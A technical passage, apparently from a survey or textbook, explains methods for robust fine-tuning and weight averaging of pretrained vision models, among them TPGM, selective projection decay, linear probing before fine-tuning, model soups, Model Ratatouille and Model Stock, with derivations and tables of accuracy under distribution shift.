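Layers may need different radii, but a base-sized vision transformer has 154 groups of weights, and trying just two radii for each would mean more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023) therefore learn the radii by gradient descent in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*. Their method, TPGM, repeats three operations.

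1. Update the weights with an ordinary step on the training data.
2. Freeze the weights and adjust the radii to lower the loss on held-out ID data.
3. Project each layer into its ball.

"Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning" reports results for a CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned on DomainNet photographs and tested on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 80.9% ID and 34.2% OOD accuracy, L2-SP gave 82.1% and 38.3%, and TPGM gave 83.6% and 39.7%. With a tenth of the training data, TPGM learned smaller radii and reached 73.2% ID and 30.4% OOD, compared with 57.4% and 19.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the batch-normalization layers came close to TPGM, at 71.0% and 30.0%. Interpolating between θ0 and θ1 did not work with this ResNet-50, because accuracy collapsed along the line between them.

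For the CLIP vision transformer ViT-B, where interpolation works, TPGM projected the weights only once, after training. In this form, TPGM is WiSE-FT with a separate α for each layer, chosen on ID data, and it doesn't restrain fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy (%) after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The OOD column is the mean over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The model chooses among all 1,000 classes, which makes ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R harder than in the usual 200-class test.

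| Method | ImageNet | OOD mean |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.7 | 44.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2 | 40.6 |
| L2-SP | 84.1 | 40.4 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.1 | 50.7 |
| TPGM | 84.2 | 48.6 |
| TPGM with an extra penalty on the radii | 82.4 | 51.4 |

Separate radii gave only slightly higher OOD accuracy than a single α at similar ID accuracy, but TPGM without the extra penalty raised OOD accuracy by 8 points and did not lower accuracy on ImageNet.

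The learned radii were smallest in the layers nearest the input. Tian and colleagues explain this with a linear model in which θ0 lies at a distance ε from the ideal weights. They bound the expected error after scaling the displacement by α:

error ≤ (1 − α)ετ + (ε + α‖θ1 − θ0‖)τ⊥.

Here τ and τ⊥ are the average lengths of a test input's components inside and outside the span of the training inputs. A small ε favours a small α, and early layers, which detect general features such as edges, probably start closest to their ideal weights. But the bound is linear in α, so its minimum is at 0 or 1. The bound can explain which layers should move less, but not the intermediate radii that TPGM learned.

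### A penalty on some layers only

L2-SP pulls on every layer at every step. In 2024, Tian and colleagues argued that this forces a choice between a weak penalty that does little and a strong one that prevents the model from fitting the new data. Their alternative, selective projection decay (SPD), checks each layer separately by computing

c = −g · (θ − θ0),

where g is the gradient of the loss for that layer. If c is positive, the downhill direction still leads away from θ0, and the layer moves freely. If c is negative, the downhill direction leads back towards θ0, although momentum from earlier steps may still carry the layer outwards. SPD then applies

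θ ← θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ0), with r = max(0, d̃ − d)/d̃,

where d and d̃ are the layer's distances from θ0 before and after the ordinary step. If a step takes a layer from a distance of 2.0 to 2.1, then λ = 1 returns it to 2.0 and λ = 2 pulls it in to 1.9.

They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B on each of DomainNet's six styles in turn and tested it on the other five. Each cell gives mean OOD accuracy (%), followed by the distance from θ0.

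| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary | L2-SP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 39.3 at 1.53 | 37.3 at 0.70 | 45.9 at 0.51 |
| Clip art | 36.4 at 0.83 | 36.5 at 0.70 | 41.4 at 0.40 |
| Paintings | 35.5 at 0.81 | 33.6 at 0.67 | 36.9 at 0.38 |
| Sketches | 34.3 at 0.95 | 35.8 at 0.67 | 39.4 at 0.40 |
| Quick drawings | 5.1 at 1.72 | 5.6 at 0.77 | 16.7 at 0.58 |
| Infographics | 34.5 at 0.85 | 34.9 at 0.70 | 40.8 at 0.36 |

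L2-SP shortened the displacement every time, by more than half for photographs and quick drawings, but average OOD accuracy stayed about the same. SPD improved OOD accuracy for all six styles and ID accuracy for all but quick drawings.

SPD also ended closest to θ0, so this table can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of choosing layers, but a second experiment can. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on clip art with twelve strengths of each penalty, tested on four other styles, and measured the distance from θ0 each time. At a distance of 0.34, L2-SP reached 78.9% ID and 41.1% OOD, while SPD reached 80.7% and 45.3%. Without any penalty, the distance was 0.59 and OOD accuracy was 41.3%. Neighbouring settings of L2-SP differed by about a point, so the 4-point OOD gap between SPD and L2-SP is unlikely to be noise.

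Within the SPD runs, distance and OOD accuracy had a correlation of −0.96, which Tian and colleagues take as support for staying close to θ0. The L2-SP runs don't fit that interpretation, because OOD accuracy stayed roughly level as the distance fell from 0.59 to 0.34, then dropped, reaching 14.9% at 0.03. ID accuracy at that last distance was only 27.3%, probably because the penalty also restricted the output layer.

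### Two displacements of equal length

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = 1 if an object is present and x₂ = 1 if its usual background is present. In the fine-tuning data, the object and the background always appear together and the correct output is 1, so the ID loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The OOD images show the background alone and the correct output is 0, so the OOD loss is w₂². The pretrained weights are (0, 0), with an ID loss of 1 and an OOD loss of 0.

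| Displacement | Length | ID loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first two displacements have the same length and the same ID loss, but only the second ruins OOD performance. The third is the shortest that fits the ID data, but it still performs worse OOD than the first. Gradient descent from (0, 0) produces the third displacement because the ID loss has the same slope in both weights.

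Adding the penalty w₁² + w₂² moves the solution to (0.33, 0.33), where both losses are 0.11. A stronger penalty shortens the displacement further without changing its direction, so ID loss rises as OOD loss falls. Penalizing only w₂ leads to (1, 0), which has zero loss on both datasets even though it is farther from θ0. SPD has no OOD data, so it can't identify harmful weights this directly, but the example shows how a selective penalty could help.

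### Penalties compared with interpolation

In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments on CLIP ViT-B/16, the L2 penalty did worse than interpolation at every strength. Each interpolated model lies at α times the full distance from the pretrained weights θ0 to the fine-tuned weights θ1, so the results also show how accuracy changes with distance from θ0 when the direction is fixed. Mean accuracy under the five shifts peaks at 63.5% at α = 0.4, so moving closer to θ0 helps only up to a point. Moving a tenth of the way back from θ1 to θ0 already adds 2.8 points under shift and 0.8 points on ImageNet.

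Penalties and interpolation can also work together. In the 2024 experiments, SPD raised CLIP ViT-B from 83.7% to 84.2% on ImageNet, and from 46.0% to 50.1% on average over four shifts (the usual five without ObjectNet). Interpolating after ordinary fine-tuning gave 80.9% on ImageNet and 55.8% on the shifts, and interpolating after SPD gave 81.7% and 56.5%. Most of the OOD gain came from interpolation, which lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

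### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also restricts the displacement, by freezing each pretrained weight matrix W0 and training two thin matrices whose product is the change, ΔW = W_up W_down. This limits the number of independent directions in ΔW but not its length. SPD can limit the length too, by selectively pulling both thin matrices towards zero.

Tian and colleagues tried this on PaliGemma-3B, a model that answers questions about images. They fine-tuned it on one question set, VQAv2, and tested it on nine others. SPD raised ID accuracy from 86.3% to 87.4% and mean OOD accuracy from 62.6% to 63.6%. They didn't report displacements for these runs, so the gain can't be attributed to a smaller displacement. Interpolation lowered mean OOD accuracy to 53.5%. The pretrained model scored 37.2% on the same sets, so moving back towards it undid useful learning.

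### Feature distortion and training the head first

Kumar and colleagues explain why fine-tuning changes a network unevenly. They divide it into a feature extractor and an output layer, or head. In their mathematical model the extractor is a matrix B, the head is a vector v, and the output for an input x is vᵀBx. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs, the squared loss has the gradient

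∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Each row of this gradient is a linear combination of training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of them, then Xu = 0, so training never changes the features Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features in directions spanned by the training inputs but not in orthogonal directions, while the same head is applied to both. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

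Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has already found the right feature, x₁ + x₂, so that B = (1, 1). All fine-tuning inputs have x₂ = 0. Training only the head gives v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. If we instead train both v and B, starting from v = 0, the training error falls as v and the first entry of B, b₁, grow together. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its initial value of 1, so training stops when vb₁ = 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The model is then exact on ID inputs, but the second entry of B is still 1, so the output for the input (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2.

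Stopping early wouldn't help, because v is even smaller earlier in the run. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, in the linear model with good pretrained features and OOD inputs outside the span of the training data, the OOD error stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning. The bound grows with the initial error of the head. This suggests training the head alone first and then the whole network. In the example, v is already 2 when training of the whole network begins, so the gradient is zero and B doesn't change. Their proof that this works assumes perfect pretrained features.

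They tested all three procedures on ten shifts. The table gives the averages and four of the shifts (accuracy, %).

| Test data | Whole network | Head only | Head first, then whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, mean of six datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| OOD, mean of ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
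| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

Without DomainNet, the OOD advantage of training only the head falls from 7 points to 5. Fine-tuning the whole network on DomainNet's roughly 20,000 sketches was also 5 points worse ID than training only the head, so some of its OOD loss may be ordinary overfitting.

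The features changed broadly as the theory predicts. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. Training the head first cut these to 0.0011 and 0.0009. The difference between ID and OOD images is much smaller than in the linear model, where some directions don't change at all. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning moved the OOD features more than the ID features. The advantage of a frozen extractor depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning reached 71% OOD accuracy on Living-17, compared with 66% for head-only training.

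Training the head first also gave higher OOD accuracy on Living-17 than the L2 penalty (82.6% against 80.0%), even though Kumar and colleagues tried 30 settings for the penalty and only six for their own method. Raising the head's learning rate tenfold gave 80.4%.

A random head can't explain all the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy that CLIP loses in fine-tuning, since CLIP's caption vectors already make a good head. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from a random head and reached 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 27.8% on ImageNet-A. Wortsman and colleagues started the same model from its caption vectors and reached 65.6% and 36.7%, with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The learning rates also differed, so the head may not account for all of that gap. But zero-shot CLIP scores 77.6% and 49.8%, so fine-tuning still loses much of this accuracy even with a good head. Tian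 and colleagues added a separate head-training stage to a CLIP ViT-B that already had its caption vectors, and mean OOD accuracy did not improve (40.2%, against 40.6% without it).

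## Averaging several fine-tuned models

Interpolation combines a fine-tuned model with θ0. One can also average the weights of fine-tuned models with each other, taking them either from different points in one run or from the ends of several runs. Either average is a single network that needs no more computation per image than an ordinary fine-tuned model.

### Averaging along one run

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, averages weights saved at regular intervals, such as after every epoch. The average can be computed without storing all the checkpoints, because if θ̄ is the mean of the first n, the next checkpoint θ changes it to (nθ̄ + θ)/(n + 1). The exponential moving average (EMA) from the section on interpolation instead updates after every step and gives recent weights more influence. With β = 0.999, it reflects mainly the last few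 thousand steps.

Each training step uses a small batch of examples, so the weights keep jittering around a good solution. Averaging helps because it cancels some of this jitter. Suppose the best value for one weight is 0.50 and four successive checkpoints have 0.56, 0.47, 0.45 and 0.54. Their mean, 0.505, is closer to 0.50 than any of the four.

Averaging weights can greatly improve accuracy on shifted data. DomainBed is a collection of five image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and clip art. A model trains on all the domains but one, and the remaining domain is the OOD test. *Model Ratatouille* (Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) lists results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 63.3% OOD accuracy, a plain average of the weights along the run 66.5%, and SWAD, which uses the validation loss to choose the checkpoints to average, 66.9%.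 An output ensemble of six separately trained networks scored 66.8%, so averaging the weights from one run did about as well with a sixth of the computation per image. These figures come from several earlier papers, and differences in training may account for part of the gaps.

Averaging across runs can add to the gains from averaging along a run. Wortsman and colleagues found in *Model soups* that SWA and EMA can improve a single fine-tuned CLIP model, and that averaging three such models improved accuracy further. For ViT-G/14, a very large image classifier, they kept a faster EMA (β = 0.999) and a slower one (β = 0.9999999) of every run. The slower average generally gave the best single model, but combining several runs worked better with the faster average. The slower average may already have removed some of the variation that averaging across runs would remove.

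### Uniform and greedy soups

A model soup is the average of several models fine-tuned from the same θ0. If S is the set of models in the soup, its weights are

θ_S = (1/|S|) Σ θ_i, summed over the models i in S.

Researchers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version with the best validation accuracy and discard the others. A soup uses the discarded models too, so it needs no training beyond these runs.

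A uniform soup averages every model from the search, so one poor model, or one separated from the others by a loss barrier, can reduce its accuracy. The greedy soup of Wortsman and colleagues therefore tests each model before including it.

1. Measure every model's accuracy on held-out ID data and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Add the next model to the average. Keep it if the held-out accuracy stays the same or rises, and remove it if the accuracy falls.
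4. Repeat step 3 until every model has had one turn.

Suppose three models score 80%, 79% and 78% on the held-out data. The average of the first two scores 81%, so the second is kept. Adding the third lowers the score to 80.5%, so it is left out, and the soup is the average of the first two. A greedy soup is always at least as accurate as the best single model on the held-out data, but not necessarily on OOD data, which the selection doesn't use.

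In the main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times. Each run used a random learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, a random length of 4 to 16 epochs, and random settings for weight decay, label smoothing and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). All runs started with the same output layer, trained beforehand on frozen CLIP features. They held out about 2% of the ImageNet training set (roughly 25,000 images) to select models. The table gives accuracy (%), starting with the method that did best under distribution shift.

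| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup, models in random order | 80.79 | 51.30 |
| Learned soup, separate coefficients per layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Output ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy output ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

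The greedy soup, which contains five of the 72 models, beats the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points under shift. The uniform soup is slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet but has the highest accuracy under shift in the table. Selecting models by ImageNet accuracy thus slightly lowers OOD accuracy. Selecting a single model this way is riskier, because the two best models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by 4 points under shift.

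*Model Stock* (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) reports that zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 63.3% on ImageNet and 48.5% under distribution shift. The best single fine-tuned model is therefore less accurate under shift than the pretrained model, while both soups are more accurate.

The output ensemble does about as well as the greedy soup, but it has to run every network on every image. However, Wortsman and colleagues found that ensembling models that differed only in random seed made their confidence match their accuracy more closely, while averaging their weights didn't.

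The learned soup replaces the accept-or-reject rule with mixing coefficients, which gradient descent adjusts on the held-out data. It has the highest ImageNet accuracy of the soups but needs all the models in memory at once.

A soup also takes more training than a single model, but in one experiment it beat a single run with the same total amount of training. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned three models with weak, medium and strong augmentation at a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁵. The average of the three scored 80.2% on ImageNet and 48.0% under distribution shift. A single run that mixed the three kinds of augmentation and lasted three times as long scored 78.4% and 42.2%. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the average scored 80.1% and 49.8%, and the single run scored 79.6% and 46.9%.

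Soups also improve stronger models, but by less. The greedy rule selected 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G/14. Averaging their weights gave a model that scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% under distribution shift, compared with 90.72% and 84.38% for the model with the best held-out accuracy. Gains were also smaller for a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a smaller and less varied dataset than CLIP's. The selection step matters most when some runs go wrong. The plain average of the 32 BERT models fine-tuned on CoLA failed completely, but the greedy soup matched the best single model.

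WiSE-FT improves soups as well. Wortsman and colleagues interpolated between θ0 and each of many fine-tuned models, and plotted accuracy under shift against ImageNet accuracy. The curves for different settings often nearly coincided, which suggested a limit that changing the settings could not overcome. Soups lay beyond these curves, and moving a soup part of the way back to θ0 further raised its accuracy under shift.

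### The angle between two displacements

On the plane through zero-shot CLIP (θ0) and two fine-tuned models (θ1 and θ2), none of the three had the lowest error on either ID or OOD data, and better weights lay between them. Wortsman and colleagues therefore asked which pairs of models gain most from averaging. The angle φ between two displacements satisfies

cos φ = (θ1 − θ0)·(θ2 − θ0) / (‖θ1 − θ0‖ ‖θ2 − θ0‖).

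The gain from averaging is

Acc(½θ1 + ½θ2) − ½[Acc(θ1) + Acc(θ2)],

where Acc is the mean accuracy over ImageNet and the five shifts. If two models score 62% and 60% and their average scores 62.5%, the gain is 1.5 points.

Pairs of fine-tuned models gained more from averaging when the angle between their displacements from the pretrained weights was larger. Changing the seed, learning rate or augmentation between the two runs made the displacements closer to perpendicular. The result covers only learning rates below 10⁻⁴, because higher rates can create an error barrier between the models. In a related experiment on ranges of settings, averaging the models from the two ends of a range usually beat the best single model in that range.

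The angle also affects how far the average lies from θ0. If both displacements have length l, their average has length l·cos(φ/2), which is 0.87l at 60 degrees and 0.71l at 90 degrees. The average of a more nearly perpendicular pair is therefore closer to θ0, and some of the gain may come from that. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the soups lie beyond the curves produced by moving single models towards θ0.

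### Fine-tuning on other tasks first

Models fine-tuned on different tasks differ more from each other than models fine-tuned on the same task. Wortsman and colleagues averaged zero-shot CLIP with six versions fine-tuned on separate datasets, including ones of food, cars and textures. They kept the caption vectors fixed, so only the image encoders differed. The averaged model was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on CIFAR-100, although none of the models had trained on that dataset's labelled images.

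Model Ratatouille uses other tasks to prepare models for a single target task. Ramé and colleagues describe five steps.

1. Take a pretrained image encoder.
2. Fine-tune one copy of it on each of several auxiliary tasks.
3. Give every copy the same new output layer, trained on the target task with the original pretrained encoder frozen.
4. Fine-tune each copy on the target task.
5. Average the resulting weights, either uniformly or with the greedy rule.

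Here the runs start from different points around θ0, whereas the runs in an ordinary soup all start from θ0 itself. The auxiliary fine-tuning requires extra training unless someone has already published suitable weights.

For each target dataset in DomainBed, Ramé and colleagues used the other four datasets as auxiliary tasks. They averaged the weights from 20 fine-tuning runs of a ResNet-50, four starting from the weights fine-tuned on each auxiliary task and four starting directly from the ImageNet weights. The table gives OOD accuracy (%) for three of the datasets and the mean over all five. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, OfficeHome contains pictures of household and office objects, and TerraIncognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras.

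| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 ordinary runs, by ID accuracy | 85.9 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 65.6 |
| Uniform soup | 88.7 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 67.6 |
| Best of 20 runs with auxiliary tasks, by ID accuracy | 89.0 | 69.9 | 46.7 | 65.6 |
| Ratatouille, uniform | 89.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 68.1 |
| Ratatouille, greedy | 90.5 | 73.4 | 49.2 | 67.9 |

The auxiliary tasks add only half a point to the uniform soup's accuracy on average, mostly from PACS and OfficeHome. Averaging improves accuracy more than the auxiliary tasks do, and it also reduces the harm from a poorly chosen auxiliary task. On TerraIncognita, training first on another task lowered the accuracy of a single selected model by almost 4 points but did not lower that of the uniform average. Greedy selection did worse there because it relies on ID accuracy and kept only a few of the runs.

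Ramé and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models making more varied mistakes. Among models fine-tuned on OfficeHome and tested on its art domain, pairs that failed on different images gained more from averaging. Mixtures worked best when about half the models had first been trained on DomainNet. Training an ordinary soup for longer didn't match the improvement, so extra training steps alone don't explain it.

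All of this depends on models being linearly connected even though they no longer share a starting point. Ramé and colleagues tested pairs of models by checking whether the interpolated model was at least as accurate as the interpolation of the two models' accuracies. Most pairs passed, and the failures were of two kinds.

- With RxRx, a set of microscope images of cells, as one of the auxiliary tasks, models were no longer connected after fine-tuning on TerraIncognita or on Camelyon, a medical dataset of tissue images. After fine-tuning on OfficeHome they still were.
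- On VLCS, another DomainBed dataset, the connection broke when the test domain was LabelMe.

They suggest that the models stay connected if either the auxiliary or the target task resembles the pretraining task. This fits the RxRx results, but it doesn't obviously fit the LabelMe failure, since VLCS consists of ordinary photographs.

### Estimating the centre from two models

Soups often need dozens of fine-tuning runs, but Model Stock needs only two because the positions of fine-tuned models follow a regular pattern. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Within each layer, the displacements from θ0 all had nearly the same length, and every pair formed nearly the same angle. The same pattern held in smaller sets of runs with other architectures, optimizers and datasets.

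The models therefore lie on a thin shell around a common centre. Points drawn from a normal distribution in many dimensions form such a shell, and Jang and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned weights in each layer follow a normal distribution. They approximated the centre by averaging all 50 models.

The formula for locating the centre follows from the equal lengths and angles. For one layer, let w1 = θ1 − θ0 and w2 = θ2 − θ0. Both have length l, so

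w1·w1 = w2·w2 = l² and w1·w2 = l² cos φ.

Let c be the average of a very large number of such displacements. The inner product of w1 with every other displacement is l² cos φ, so w1·c = l² cos φ. Averaging this over all the models gives c·c = l² cos φ too.

Now let m = (w1 + w2)/2 be the midpoint of the two models. It satisfies

m·c = l² cos φ and m·m = l²(1 + cos φ)/2.

The point tm on the line from θ0 to the midpoint is closest to c when c − tm is perpendicular to m, which means that m·c = t(m·m). Solving for t gives

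t = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ).

No other point in the plane through θ0, θ1 and θ2 is closer, because c has the same inner product with w1 as with w2.

At 60 degrees, cos φ = 0.5 and t = 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. The merged model is two-thirds of the way from θ0 to the midpoint, so θ0, θ1 and θ2 each contribute a third. Its distance from the centre is 0.41l, compared with 0.50l for the midpoint and 0.71l for a single fine-tuned model. At 90 degrees, t is zero because the two runs have no direction in common. With N models, the formula becomes t = N cos φ / (1 + (N − 1) cos φ), which approaches 1 as N grows.

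The angle differs between layers, so Model Stock computes a separate t for each. Biases and the output layer have small angles and stay close to their fine-tuned values, while attention and other large weight matrices move further back towards θ0. With one angle for the whole network, the method scored 46.4% under distribution shift, compared with 48.8% with separate angles. By default, it merges the two runs after every epoch and continues training from the merged weights, but it can also merge once at the end.

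The table compares plain averages with Model Stock merges made after training. Accuracy is in percent, and the runs differ only in random seed.

| Weights | Distance from the centre | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 13.1 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| Average of 2 | 9.2 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of 3 | 7.4 | 80.4 | 48.2 |
| Average of 5 | 5.6 | 80.5 | 48.5 |
| Average of 50 | about 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |
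| Model Stock merge of 2 | 7.6 | 80.3 | 50.4 |
| Model Stock merge of 3 | 6.5 | 80.4 | 50.2 |

Plain averages are more accurate on both kinds of data the closer they are to the centre, and averaging just two models gives more than half of the total gain. Jang and colleagues also added random noise to the centre. The resulting models were about as accurate on ImageNet as fine-tuned models at the same distance from the centre.

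Closeness to the centre explains accuracy under shift less well. The average of three models and the Model Stock merge of two lie at almost the same distance from the centre, but the merge scores 2.2 points higher under shift. It also scores higher than the average of all 50 models. Unlike a plain average, the merge includes the pretrained weights θ0, so its advantage under shift probably comes from moving back towards them, as in WiSE-FT.

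Maps of OOD error support this reading. For each of the five shifted test sets, Jang and colleagues mapped the error on the plane through θ0, one fine-tuned model and the average of 50 such models. In every map, the point of lowest error lay on the line from θ0 to the centre. This point was near the ImageNet optimum for ImageNet-V2 and much closer to θ0 for harder shifts such as ImageNet-A. The best t therefore depends on the shift, but the formula, which uses only the angle, gives the same t for all of them.

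With its default of merging every epoch, Model Stock came close to much larger soups on CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Method | Fine-tuning runs | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 78.4 | 47.0 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.8 | 52.1 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.9 | 51.0 |

Longer training with stronger augmentation raised Model Stock's accuracy to 81.2% on ImageNet but lowered it to 48.7% under shift, about 2 points below the greedy soup of Wortsman and colleagues. On CLIP ViT-B/16, Model Stock scored 84.1% on ImageNet and averaged 60.9% over the five shifts. Wortsman and colleagues had used the same architecture with a different fine-tuning recipe, and their WiSE-FT model at α = 0.5 scored lower on ImageNet (81.7%) but higher under shift (63.0%).

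Jang and colleagues also question whether soups benefit from varied settings. They took pairs of settings from a greedy soup and averaged 20 seeds for each setting to get two centres per pair. Interpolating between single models improved ImageNet accuracy, but interpolating between the centres didn't. They conclude that soups work mainly by reducing random variation. This may hold for ImageNet, but the test didn't measure accuracy under shift. Under shift, the average of 50 seeds scored 48.9%, while the uniform soups with varied settings scored over 51%. Some of those settings used low learning rates, which keep models closer to θ0, so variety may not be the only reason for the higher scores.

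### Choosing the mixture with OOD data

If the best position depends on the shift, a few labelled OOD images could help find it. Buades and Lisani (2026) propose a method for this in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (a barycentre is the average of several points). The search starts from θ0 and two fine-tuned models and uses only evaluations, without further training.

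1. Average θ1 and θ2 to get a third candidate.
2. Move each candidate along its line to θ0, trying α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and also 1.2 to 1.8, which lie beyond the candidate. Replace the candidate whenever validation accuracy improves.
3. Average the three updated candidates to get a fourth.
4. Repeat step 2 for all four with α between 0.96 and 1.04.
5. Keep the candidate with the highest validation accuracy.

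The search takes about 60 evaluations, and every candidate lies in the plane through θ0, θ1 and θ2. Buades and Lisani applied it to CLIP ViT-B/32 models from the Model Stock project. They validated on either about 2% of the ImageNet training set or 20% of one OOD dataset, and tested on the remaining 80%. The OOD column shows the average accuracy (%) on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

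| Method | Data used for selection | ImageNet | OOD mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Better fine-tuned model | none | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Average of the two models | none | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | none | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet-A | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet-R | 71.3 | 51.4 |
| Barycentric search | ImageNet-Sketch | 77.2 | 51.9 |

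Using only ImageNet data, the search does slightly worse than the Model Stock formula on both measures. With OOD data, it gains about 3 points under shift but loses 2.5 to 8.4 points on ImageNet. The gains carry over to other shifts. Selecting on sketches gave 35.7% on ImageNet-A, the same as selecting on ImageNet-A itself and 3.3 points above Model Stock.

The comparison favours the search, which uses 20% of ImageNet-Sketch, about 10,000 labelled images, while Model Stock uses no OOD data. Buades and Lisani also don't compare the search with WiSE-FT tuned on the same images. The search mostly moves candidates along lines to θ0, so averaging the two models and choosing a single α on those images might give much of the same gain.

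## Why averaged weights do better under distribution shift

Models made by averaging or interpolating weights often do better on shifted data than the models they combine. Averaging weights may help because it gives nearly the same predictions as averaging the models' outputs, because it cancels random differences between training runs, or because it dilutes misleading cues that only some of the models use. These explanations overlap, and none of them covers all the evidence. Another proposed explanation, that averaging finds flatter regions of the loss surface, needs separate treatment.

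### Averaged weights as an approximate ensemble

Let θ̄ be the average of M fine-tuned models, and let Δ_m = θ_m − θ̄ be the difference between model m and the average. If this difference is small, the network's output is nearly linear in it:

f(x, θ_m) = f(x, θ̄) + ∇f(x, θ̄)·Δ_m + terms of order ‖Δ_m‖².

Averaging the left-hand side over all M models gives the prediction of the output ensemble. On the right, the linear terms cancel because the differences Δ_m sum to zero. The ensemble and the averaged model therefore differ only by terms on the order of the squared distance between the models.

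In the two-weight network w₁w₂x from the section on interpolation, the outputs of the ensemble and the averaged weights differed by 0.5 for the models (1, 1) and (3, 2) and the input x = 1. If the second model were only half as far from the first, at (2, 1.5), the ensemble would output 2 and the averaged weights would output 1.875. Halving the distance between the models cuts the gap to 0.125, a quarter of its original size.

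Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested the approximation on OfficeHome, one of the DomainBed datasets. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on clip art, product pictures and photographs, then measured their accuracy on artworks. For groups of two to nine models with the same starting weights and similar training settings, the averaged weights were almost as accurate as the output ensemble, and the small difference consistently favored the averaged weights.

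The approximation also helps explain why close models have no loss barrier between them. Cross-entropy is convex in the class scores, so an output ensemble's loss is never higher than the mean loss of its members. If the averaged weights give nearly the same scores as the ensemble, their loss can't be much higher than that mean.

### The loss gap between a soup and an ensemble

Wortsman and colleagues derived a formula for the remaining difference between a soup of two models and their ensemble. Let θ(α) = (1 − α)θ1 + αθ2 be the soup, and let the ensemble average the two models' class scores with the same coefficients. Then

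L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½α(1 − α) · ( −d²L_soup/dα² + β² E_x Var[Δf_Y(x)] ).

Here Δf(x) = f(x, θ2) − f(x, θ1) is the difference between the models' scores, one number per class. The variance is over classes Y, drawn with the probabilities the soup assigns them. The constant β rescales the scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy.

With β = 1, the formula follows in three steps.

1. At position α, a smooth curve lies below the straight line between its ends by about ½α(1 − α) times its second derivative. Each class score of the soup is therefore lower than the ensemble's by ½α(1 − α)f″, where f″ is the second derivative of that score along the line.
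2. Let g be the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the class scores. The difference in loss is then about −½α(1 − α) E[g·f″].
3. The second derivative of the soup's loss along the line is approximately the variance term plus E[g·f″]. Solving for E[g·f″] and substituting it into step 2 gives the formula.

The first term favours the soup when the loss curve between the models is bowl-shaped, with a positive second derivative. The second term is never negative, so it always favours the ensemble. This second term is small if the two models give similar scores or if the soup is confident. Suppose there are two classes, and moving from θ1 to θ2 raises one class's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. The variance is 1 if the soup gives each class a probability of 50%, but only 0.04 if it gives them 99% and 1%.

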